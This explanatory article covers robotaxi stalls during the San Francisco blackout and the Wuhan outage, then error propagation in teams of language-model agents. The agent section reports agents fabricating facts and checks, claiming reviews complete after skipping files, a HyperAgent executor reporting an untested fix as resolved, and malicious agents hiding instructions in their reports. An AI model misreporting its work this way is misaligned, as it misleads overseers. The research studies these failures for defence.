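When a traffic signal has no power, a Waymo car treats the intersection as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a request for a person to confirm that it can go. Waymo introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they worked in smaller power cuts, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

The answers come from remote assistants, who advise the cars but don't drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants respond to specific requests and don't monitor cars continuously, and that the car's software can reject their advice. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

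Waymo's figure from 17 February 2026, two months after the power cut, is about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, including that team, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is 43 cars per assistant, or 84 seconds of help per car per hour if the whole fleet is on the road. By the fan-out estimate, this ratio is workable as long as the cars rarely need help and don't all need it at once.

A confirmation check resembles a veto, except that the car stays stopped until someone approves. In Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, the system could fire unless the operator intervened. Waiting for approval is the safer default for one car at one intersection, but when hundreds of cars are waiting for the same few people, every late answer leaves a car in the road.

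The power cut began with a fire at a substation and darkened about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars, which normally meet a dead traffic signal only occasionally, met one after another. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors at a March 2026 hearing that the cars got through without many problems at first, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening the cars were sending the assistants more requests than they could handle, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer.

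Waymo could have reduced the number of requests by suspending its service sooner. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response, told the supervisors that Waymo tries to get passengers to their destinations, so it didn't immediately cancel trips under way. The power company's estimates of when the lights would come back had also been too optimistic. When Waymo did suspend the service, it had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Sending them all back at once would have taken them through the same dark intersections and probably produced more requests.

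### Stoppages and stalled cars

*SB 1246* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of a robotaxi bill, reports that Waymo's fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Many accounts of that night mention about 1,500 stalled robotaxis, as does the hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, but that figure refers to stoppages rather than cars. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so each stopped about twice on average.

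According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and first responders did so in at least two of those cases. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency management department, said that responders had moved many of the stalled cars, so two may be an undercount. At least three cars delayed emergency services. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

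City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company's leadership directly. SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests from cars that had left the cars stranded. As a result, people who knew which car was blocking an ambulance couldn't get through.

Waymo points out that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. With 1,593 stoppages, that is one long stop for every four or five crossings. This ratio isn't a failure rate, because a car can stop for reasons other than a signal, and a crossing may count as successful even if the car waited a long time first. Neither count shows how long the stopped cars obstructed traffic, which Waymo declined to tell the supervisors. In January it had withheld even the number of stoppages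 as a trade secret.

### How the queue grows

A made-up example shows why the delays can start suddenly. If each of the 70 assistants takes one minute per request, together they can clear 4,200 an hour. There is almost no wait as long as the cars send fewer than that at a steady rate. If the cars send 7,500 an hour, the backlog grows by 3,300 an hour, or 55 a minute.

It can't grow at that rate for long, because a car that is already waiting has no new intersection to ask about. Suppose the 7,500 requests come from 800 cars, so that each car drives for 6.4 minutes between one request and the next. The assistants answer 70 cars a minute and need 800 / 70 = 11.4 minutes to get through the whole fleet. Each car spends 6.4 of those minutes driving and the other five standing still, so about 350 cars are stationary at any moment. The same calculation gives rough figures for other conditions:

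| Conditions (all numbers illustrative) | Cars stopped at any moment | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|
| 70 assistants, one minute per request | 350 | 5 minutes |
| 70 assistants, two minutes per request | 580 | 16 minutes |
| 70 assistants, one minute per request, half as many requests per minute of driving | 60 | 1 minute |
| 125 assistants, one minute per request | 110 | 1 minute |

If an assistant needs twice as much time, a car stands still for more than three times as long. A blackout could easily slow the assistants down, because they have to make out cross traffic on an unlit street and because police officers were directing the cars by hand at some intersections.

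The real demand must have been much lower than in this example, which produces 4,200 five-minute stops every hour. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a check, 70 assistants taking a minute each could have handled them in 100 minutes. A shortage of assistants explains the delays only if the requests came in bunches, took far longer than a minute or competed with requests from other cities. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, because Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

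Poor handling of the queue may also have contributed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests as a wider problem in the industry, and warns that they can cause spiralling delays, worse than understaffing alone would. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

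### Where a car stops, and which car moves first

A self-driving car that can't continue its trip is supposed to enter a fallback state called a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that keeps the risk of a crash low. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars do this, typically by pulling over, if they can't communicate with an assistant in time.

Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state. On the industry's scale of autonomy, a level 3 car relies on a person to take over when its software can't cope, while a level 4 car has to reach a safe state by itself. If a car simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith thinks it is arguably level 3, even with nobody at the wheel.

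Images from San Francisco also showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

Suppose Car A sends a request at 8:00 to cross an intersection. Car B, stopped across A's exit, sends one at 8:05. Each request takes ten minutes to reach an assistant, and the assistants answer in order. Car A gets its answer at 8:10 but can't move because B is blocking its exit. Car B gets its answer at 8:15 and drives off. By then the traffic has changed, so A needs a new check and waits until 8:25. If the software had put B first at 8:10, both cars could have left within a couple of minutes, and the assistants would have answered two requests instead of three.

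If cars block one another in a ring around a city block, answering their requests in a different order will not free them, and someone has to back one of them out. To recognise either case, a system would need to know the cars' relative positions. Waymo already has each car's location, so it could probably do this for its own fleet, though the jam also includes other drivers' cars and buses.

### Wuhan: a stop without a published cause

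Traffic police in Wuhan began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. In a statement early the next morning, they said that multiple Apollo Go cars had stopped on the roads and that nobody was hurt (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). They said a preliminary investigation suggested a system failure, but they were still looking for the exact cause.

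The statement does not give the number of cars that stopped. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* attributes the figure of at least 100 to a traffic officer who spoke in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet. Apollo Go had hundreds of cars in the city, so part of the fleet may have kept running.

The evidence for a network fault is indirect. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about half an hour an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central computers was more likely than a failure of the driving software. This is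 an informed guess based on so many cars stopping together, which a bad software update could also have caused.

By July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, presented the network fault as established, though it cited no official finding. It said the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy, and they stopped where they were. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause by late that month.

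If the commentary is right, the cars stopped because of their fallback state, as the Navy's idling boats did. A car can stop in place without outside help, but on a fast road this leaves it in the path of the traffic behind it. Videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars. The passenger Wang interviewed could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. His car left the main carriageway only after its onboard emergency system responded.

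Zhu says that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. To do that, a car needs its own sensors and software, and a place to stop, which some stretches of elevated road don't have. Where there is no place to stop, the car could continue slowly to the next exit if its software can drive safely without the link. Stopping in the lane makes sense only if the car's own sensors or driving software can't be relied on, and a lost connection isn't evidence of that.

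In San Francisco, by contrast, the assistants could reach the cars, but not quickly enough. Smith notes that if the power cut had also taken down all wireless communication, Waymo's cars would have had no remote assistance.

### Fewer requests, triage and more staff

After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Reducing requests to human assistants works quickly, as the third row of the table shows, and needs no extra staff, but it also means fewer human checks. If the software misjudged one dark intersection in 1,000 and an assistant caught nine out of ten such mistakes, the expected number of uncaught mistakes over 7,000 crossings would rise from 0.7 with every crossing checked to seven with none checked. These rates are hypothetical, and Waymo never checked every crossing. But every car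 runs the same software, so a mistake in how it handles blackouts could recur all over the city.

Human checks can also introduce mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. An assistant rushing through a long queue may well make more such errors. Waymo should probably drop checks at intersections that look routine and keep them where the cameras show something unusual, such as an officer directing traffic.

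Waymo's changes also include triage, which means answering the most urgent requests first. Triage doesn't add capacity, but if 5% of the 7,500 hourly requests in the example were urgent, the assistants could answer those 375 almost at once while the other cars waited slightly longer. It is hard to tell which requests are urgent, however. A car's cameras may not see an ambulance stuck three vehicles back, so the hotline for emergency services needs staff who don't also handle the cars' requests.

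Extra staff would make it possible to keep the checks. In the example, 125 assistants could answer all 7,500 requests, which is 55 more than are on duty. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters in a story carried by Cyprus Mail that the federal government should ensure backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Keeping 55 trained people idle for a blackout that may come once in several years is expensive, though a company could train other employees to step in. None of them could help if the connection to the cars had failed.

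Even then, people on the spot can move a Waymo car by hand using its manual override, but this puts the work on whoever happens to be there. Carroll complained that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. Moving a car this way can also be slow. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, describes an autonomous vehicle stranded near a grass fire in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. Supervisors and Waymo discussed having delivery workers from companies such as DoorDash attend to stalled cars, which would at least leave the firefighters free.

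### California's response

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026. Before that, it could penalise a company that broke its rules only by suspending or revoking the company's permit. It can now also limit a fleet's size, its hours or the roads it uses, and companies must report when their cars become immobilised.

Since July 2026, a state law that predates the blackout has required a company to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also order cars to leave or avoid an area. The company then has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet, but a car stuck behind another can't leave.

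The newer SB 1246 goes further. The version that went to the Assembly's transportation committee in June required one remote worker for every five robotaxis, or 600 for a fleet of 3,000. The committee's analysis cites a study in which people did best when supervising five to seven vehicles and tended to micromanage when they had only three. But the study was about continuous monitoring, while Waymo's assistants only answer requests. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to an earlier ratio of one to three because it didn't account for how many requests the cars actually make. The objection is sound, since two fleets of the same size can need very different numbers of assistants, and one fleet's needs can change within an hour during a power outage.

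Legislators dropped the ratio. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), instead requires companies to have enough staff to respond immediately whenever someone requests their support for a call or incident. A company must also tell local emergency services where its cars are when a fleetwide failure may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency response, and send technicians if it can't recover the cars remotely. An earlier draft required notice of any event that could affect multiple cars with the same software or communications. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned in *SB 1246* (2026) that this could overload responders with notices about minor incidents.

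The governor signed the law on 30 September 2026, but it doesn't take effect until July 2028. Courts can then impose penalties of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

On 17 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" there, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). The ban was unrelated to the blackout and followed incidents in which the cars drove through construction zones.

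### China's response

China reacted faster and more broadly. In April 2026 it suspended new permits for highly automated vehicles, so companies couldn't add robotaxis or expand to new cities, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Three government agencies told cities to review their programmes, and Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

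The review ended in late June, and some cities gradually began issuing permits again. From early July, Wuhan residents posted videos of Apollo Go cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports that in October the carmaker Xpeng announced that it had received a licence to carry paying passengers in its robotaxis in Guangzhou. No cause has been published, so people outside the government and Baidu can't judge whether anyone has fixed the fault, or whether other companies' cars have it too.

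In August the Chinese government released a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard includes an override for deactivating the system, according to CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Such an override can stop a car that is driving dangerously, but it wouldn't have moved the cars stopped on Wuhan's ring roads.

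Another requirement relates more closely to what may have gone wrong there. According to the 凤凰网 commentary, the draft that officials sent for approval in June requires a car's own system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, without leaving the problem to remote staff. California's staffing rule makes an exception when a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control has cut off the car. An earthquake could easily cause such a failure, and the cars would then have to find a safe place to stop by themselves, however many assistants Waymo had on duty.

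## Errors passed along in teams of language-model agents

Waymo's cars share software and remote assistants, but they don't plan their trips from one another's reports. Language-model agents working in a team use such reports to plan almost every step. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Reid and colleagues describe its work as a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text.

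In many teams one agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts, assigns each part to another agent and revises the plan as results come in. In Magentic-One, which researchers often study, the orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and an agent that runs commands. Agents in a team pass one another messages and files, and in some teams they also share a memory.

Suppose a company asks a team of language-model agents to buy 200 printer cartridges from the cheapest supplier. A research agent collects prices, a comparison agent chooses a supplier and a purchasing agent places the order. The research agent opens last year's price list and writes "Supplier A charges £40". Because that price is out of date, the team buys from the wrong supplier, even though the other two agents do their jobs correctly.

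### Claims without error bars

A drone's position estimate usually comes with a variance, so other drones can give it more or less weight. The message about Supplier A has nothing comparable, so the comparison agent can't tell whether the research agent read the price that morning, found it on an old page or made it up. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, warn that a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified" without anything looking wrong. They cite a study in which coding agents skipped some of the files they had to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed the review was complete or didn't disclose the skipped files.

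The agents in a team often run on the same model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If that model misreads price tables with a certain layout, a second agent sent to check the price will probably misread it too. This is a common-cause failure, and the agents' agreement is weak evidence that the price is right, just as the matching reports from the Patriot batteries were weak evidence.

Language-model agents are easier to stop than robots, because a halted program doesn't drift into a shipping lane like a boat or fall out of the sky like a drone, but undoing what the agents have done can be much harder. If someone stops all three agents a second after the purchase, the company has still ordered the cartridges.

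### How 95 runs failed

Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, taken from two public collections. Most tasks were questions that required research, and some were programming jobs. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each full log and filled in a 38-field form that recorded where the error began, how it spread, whether anything in the log contradicted it, how the team responded and which safeguards could have reached it. Claude had to cite a place in the log for every step it named on the form, so that a reader could check it.

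The errors usually began early. In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the 95 runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between error and symptom was two-thirds of the run. Across all 95 runs, the median number of recorded hops, or points at which the team reused the error, was five between origin and symptom, with a range of two to eight. The most common path led from a wrong belief (a statement that an agent's later steps treat as true) to a message to an action, as with the cartridges.

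In 42% of the runs, the original error was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent fabricated something, such as a fact or a check it had never made. Misread or dropped observations accounted for 11%, and they typically surfaced after 8.5 steps, compared with five for fabrications. In ten runs, the manager of a team passed on a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the other agents never received the real question.

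In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. This is weak evidence that teams rarely recover, because the sample contains only failures. A team that found and corrected its error would usually have finished the task and been left out of the sample. The logs are more useful for showing how recovery fails. Typically, the orchestrator noticed that the team was repeating itself and chose a different next step, but it left the mistaken belief in place, and the team got stuck in a different loop.

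Nobody has checked a sample of Claude's forms by hand. Some outside support comes from human annotators, who had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that mistake in 52 of them. In 37 runs Claude placed the origin earlier than the annotators' mark, usually because the wrong assumption was already in the plan when an agent acted on it. The runs took place in test environments and rarely touched an outside system, so they can't show how often such errors do lasting damage.

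Sometimes a team's wrong answer does not come from any of its agents. In 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs in the larger collection, the model provider's content filter rejected a request, which crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, most often the web surfer. An engineer who trusted their labels would have tried to fix an agent that had not caused the final answer.

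### The test that nobody carried out

Wang and colleagues also follow a published run by HyperAgent, a team of programs that repairs software. The team had to fix a fault in Matplotlib, a chart-drawing library, that made one slider stop other controls on the screen from responding. A planner directed a navigator that searched the code, an editor that changed it and an executor that ran it.

After four handoffs to the navigator and one to the editor, the team had a proposed fix. The executor wrote and ran a test script, which opened a window with a chart and waited for someone to move the slider. Nobody moved it, and the only output was a routine message about fonts. The executor noted that a person would have to operate the chart by hand.

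In its report to the planner, the executor nevertheless listed the steps for operating the controls and concluded that the problem "has been resolved". The last line of the report was "The above output is just an example". The planner thanked the executor for the results, wrote that the solution "has been tested" and ended the task.

The error became an accepted fact after only one handoff. The executor's report mixed a real observation, the font message, with an imagined result, and the planner dropped the sentence that distinguished the two. The fix may have been correct, but the team had no evidence that it was. Wang and colleagues suggest that the planner should read the test record directly, and that software should prevent a task from ending until any required test has run.

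### Fourteen kinds of failure

The original labels for the HyperAgent run come from MAST, a taxonomy that Mert Cemri and co-authors published in 2025 in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
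| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting differently from the stated reasoning |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

In MAST, the HyperAgent run falls under "disobeying the role specification" and "withholding information". Wang and colleagues used MAST's modes to label the symptoms in their 95 runs, but devised their own categories for the causes because a symptom doesn't identify its cause. They labelled 44 runs "checking incorrectly". Of these, 16 began with a bad decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a corrupted handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a defective task description. Telling the checking agent to be more careful would do little for the six teams with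 a corrupted handoff, because their checker was given the wrong task.

### Correct parts that don't fit

A team can also fail when every agent does its own part correctly. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an online shop that marks an order as "cancelled" both when the customer cancels it and when the payment times out. The company decides to call the timed-out orders "expired". One agent changes the main system while another updates the code that outside programs use to read orders. If the agents work from different versions of the definition, each change can pass its own tests, but the two together can still misreport orders.

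This is miscoordination, and inspecting either agent alone wouldn't reveal it. Reid and colleagues explain that the remedy depends on who governs the agents. A company that runs all of them can stop the whole team and give every agent the same definition. If one agent belongs to a supplier, the company can correct only its own agents, and the two firms need an agreement on who may halt or correct what. In an open environment, such as the public internet, there may be nobody with the authority to halt or correct the agents.

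Messages can also lose content between agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages in a study of more than 29,000 runs. About 80% of the 15,882 faults that took effect ended in a failed task. Of the failures with complete records, 21% gave no immediate sign of trouble, but the share was 76% when a message had lost part of its content. For example, if "£40 each, minimum order 500" arrives as "£40 each", it still looks complete.

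Teams with a flat layout completed 53% of tasks despite the faults, compared with about 3% for teams that worked in a fixed sequence or a hierarchy. This raw gap overstates the benefit of the flat layout. On a matched set of faults, switching to the flat layout rescued 19% to 27% of the failed runs, while changing the language model rescued at most 4.5%. A company that wants its team to keep working despite bad messages should probably consider the layout before paying for a better model.

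Nearly all of the flat layout's advantage came when an agent sent its evidence to another agent that had to check it or decide on it. The receiving agent could often get the same evidence by another route. Recovery failed when the fault had reached every available route.

### Which safeguards would have reached the error

For each of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues' form listed every safeguard that could have both detected the error and acted on the affected part of the system. It also showed which of these was the most direct.

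| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 70 | 11 |
| A statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files, pages or systems | 41 | 17 |
| A rule that ends or escalates stalled and repeated work | 38 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
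| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Automated tests | 20 | 8 |
| Saving and restoring checkpoints | 1 | 0 |

Claude made these judgements by reading the logs. Nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place, and a judge with access to the evidence might have ignored it, as the agents did. Requiring a recorded source may be more dependable because a program can enforce it. The program can refuse to store "Supplier A charges £40" unless the agent attaches the page and its date, which would have exposed the old price list.

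Even modest recovery makes long jobs much more likely to survive. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Let c(t) be the probability that a run is free of errors at step t, and x(t) the probability that it contains an error but can still recover. Then

c(t+1) = (1 − q) c(t) + r x(t)

x(t+1) = q c(t) + (1 − r − b) x(t)

where q is the chance that a new error enters an error-free run at each step, r is the chance that the team removes an existing error, and b is the chance that the error becomes an irreversible failure. With q at 3%, b at 5% and no recovery, about 11% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. Halving the rate of new errors raises this to 31%, and so does leaving it alone and giving the team a 5% chance per step of removing an error. With a 25% chance, 64% survive. The percentages are invented, but they explain why a team of fallible agents can do long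 jobs if something reliably catches the errors.

### Checkpoints and actions that happen twice

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, and a rollback restores it. Checkpoints come last in the table because they don't detect errors. If something else had detected the error, restoring the agent's state to just before it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had already entered state that several agents shared.

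Restoring a checkpoint can also make an agent repeat actions that affect the outside world. Suppose the purchasing agent orders the cartridges, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The harness restores the last checkpoint, which contains no record of the order, so the agent places it again. The company now has 400 cartridges from the two orders.

Wang and colleagues cite two 2026 benchmarks on repeated actions. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, leading models repeated an action that was still in progress or had arrived twice in 56% to 74% of episodes. The standard protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and ignore it. Putting one on every write cut duplicates in LIMBO from 28% to 4%.

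Keys used to detect duplicate requests work less well with agents than with ordinary programs, because an agent writes its request from scratch each time. If the first order read "cartridges, black, x200", the second might read "200 black cartridges", and a key calculated from the wording would differ. It is safer for the harness to assign the key to the purchase itself and store it outside the state that a rollback restores.

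Some newer systems hold outgoing actions in a queue until the whole set passes a check. Others record a compensating action for each change, such as a cancellation for each order. The queue adds delay, and a compensating action can fail, for example if the supplier has already shipped. Both methods require someone to decide beforehand which actions matter enough to protect.

### A second opinion with its own evidence

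An independent check helps only if it catches errors that the first check missed. Let M₁ be the event that the first check misses an error and M₂ the event that the second does. The chance that both miss it is

P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁),

where the second factor is the chance that the second check misses an error, given that the first one did. Suppose agents get 10% of their results wrong and each check misses 20% of the errors. If the checks are independent, 0.4% of all results are wrong and pass both. If they use the same model and the same documents, the second might miss 90% of whatever the first missed, and the figure is then 1.8%. Without the second check it would have been 2%, so the company has paid for a second check and gained almost nothing.

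Giving the checker different evidence is therefore more useful than adding another vote. The checker for the cartridges should open the supplier's current price page instead of only rereading the research agent's summary. Wang and colleagues cite a study of programs that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling them used a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes was equally safe but blocked 7.4%.

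### Replanning without the failed agent's explanation

When an agent reports a failure, the orchestrator usually reads the agent's explanation and changes the plan, but the explanation can carry the original error into the new plan. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a team whose planner never reads such explanations. This design is meant to resist malicious agents that hide instructions in their reports, but it also keeps honest mistakes in those reports from reaching the planner.

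In Kaer, the failed agent chooses one or more reasons from a fixed list based largely on MAST, such as an ambiguous instruction, a missing file, information it could not find or a result it could not confirm. The planner receives only these reasons, the task, the current plan and the history of earlier repairs. It can run a step again, reword it, change its permissions, give it to another agent, add or remove steps, or change which results a step receives. The orchestrator checks the new plan against preset rules and limits the number of repairs.

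Kaer does not roll anything back, so the results of completed steps stay. An agent that retries its own step gets back its earlier notes, which could include the belief that misled it. A replacement agent starts without those notes, so reassigning the step is the better repair if the original agent has misunderstood something.

Mallick and colleagues compared Kaer with Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply, and with a version of Kaer whose planner reads the failed agent's explanation. They ran each of 14 tasks designed to need replanning five times on each of three language models. In separate runs, they replaced one agent with a malicious one.

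| System | Tasks completed with honest agents (GPT-5.6 Sol / GPT-5.6 Terra / DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Attacks blocked (same models) |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91% / 79% / 84% | 35% / 48% / 50% |
| Kaer, planner reads the explanation | 74% / 60% / 51% | 76% / 76% / 72% |
| Kaer | 64% / 66% / 41% | 92% / 88% / 80% |

The protection reduces the number of tasks Kaer completes. With honest agents, its completion rate was 13 to 43 percentage points lower than Magentic-One's. Hiding the explanation accounts for only part of this. It lowered the rate by ten points on two of the models, and on the third Kaer did slightly better without it. Kaer struggled when the planner needed a detail that the fixed list can't express. The list could express that an agent had not found the revenue figures, for instance, but not that a file pointed to the web page where they were.

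Kaer's other weakness, which is more worrying for ordinary faults, is that it replans only when a step reports failure. A wrong result marked as a success therefore goes straight to the next agent. Most of the errors in Wang and colleagues' runs spread this way. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, every step reported success in about a third of the failed runs. Magentic-One completed most of those tasks because its orchestrator read the replies and could detect that something was wrong.

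Mallick and colleagues then added a check in which a language model compares each supposedly successful result with its instructions. If the result fails, the planner again receives only reasons from the list. With the check, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 38 of 70 tasks, up from 29, while the other models' totals changed little. The check requires an extra model call for every successful step. It used the same model as the planner, so it may miss the same errors.

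### Where a person can usefully step in

As a team of agents grows, people soon become unable to approve every step. If 1,000 agents each take one action a minute and each action takes ten seconds to check, the team needs 167 people working without breaks. Wang and Liu point out that a company can add agents as fast as it can pay for computing, while the capacity to judge and accept their work grows much more slowly. Unchecked work then piles up, or people approve it without looking.

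Even a careful reviewer who checks one step at a time might miss the error. Choosing the cheapest supplier from a list and ordering from that supplier are both sensible steps, and the mistake is visible only to someone who compares the price with its source. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because their routine checks weren't suited to finding them. Someone asked to approve the HyperAgent fix would probably have accepted the words "has been tested", but might well have refused if shown the font message instead.

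A person's time is better spent at a few points. One is the start, once the orchestrator has written its plan and the other agents' instructions. Thirteen of the 95 errors entered while the team was setting up the task, and the person who asked the question is well placed to notice if the agents have received a different one. Another is just before an action that is hard to reverse, such as a payment or a deletion. If one action in 500 is like this, the 1,000 agents produce two a minute, and one reviewer can check both in 20 seconds. Similarly, Kaer asks the user for permission only when a repair needs an ability that the user didn't grant at the outset.

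A pause is most useful when the team has stopped making progress. Wang and colleagues describe a single agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. A rule that alerted a person after the third identical report would have saved most of the 22 minutes this took. The person would also have had to change the account name back, because pausing the agent or rolling it back would not have restored it.

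Correcting an error is harder than pausing the agents, because the error may be stored in several places. If the company's buyer corrects Supplier A's price in the comparison table but not in the shared memory, the next agent to read the memory can put the wrong price, £40, back in the table. The buyer has to stop the agents that use the price, correct every copy and redo the work that relied on the wrong one. A record of which agent used which fact would make this possible without restarting the whole job.

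### A thousand agents without a researcher in charge

Anthropic has tried running a very large team with almost no human direction. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) compares two projects to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the first, which Anthropic published in September 2026, a researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. A platform solved this problem by recording how each statement depended on smaller ones and which of these were ready to work on.

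In the second project, 1,000 agents running on a newer model produced the proof in 28.7 hours without that platform or a researcher's guidance. One agent led and 999 helped. They claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database, without an auction, and stored their work in a shared code repository. The proof was one-seventh as long.

The lead agent took over decisions that a researcher might have made. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the lead began by dividing the 60 statements among groups of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes the team had proved three. The lead then postponed 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and assigned nearly everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. One agent had put the chance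 of finishing the hardest part at under 1%, and the team might have given up if it had treated that estimate as a fact. The lead later assigned about 750 helpers to that part, and they finished it by splitting it into 2,418 smaller tasks.

People had chosen the goal, listed the 60 statements and supplied definitions, a one-sentence outline and 47 results proved in the first project, so the comparison doesn't show that human direction is unnecessary. The second team also had a newer model, so the time saved can't be attributed to the researcher's absence. Software still supervised each step, with a classifier checking every command and file edit before it ran and a separate monitor reviewing the actions afterwards. The agents had no internet access, so they had little opportunity to do anything irreversible outside the project.

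The engineers also removed a common cause of failure by giving each agent its own virtual machine. When they had run 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

Above all, the task had an unusually good check. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so a false belief about a proof could waste time but could not become an accepted result. Buying cartridges and most office work have no equivalent check. Reid and colleagues give the example of law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the result. A legal team of 1,000 agents could produce drafts just as quickly, but lawyers would still have to read them.

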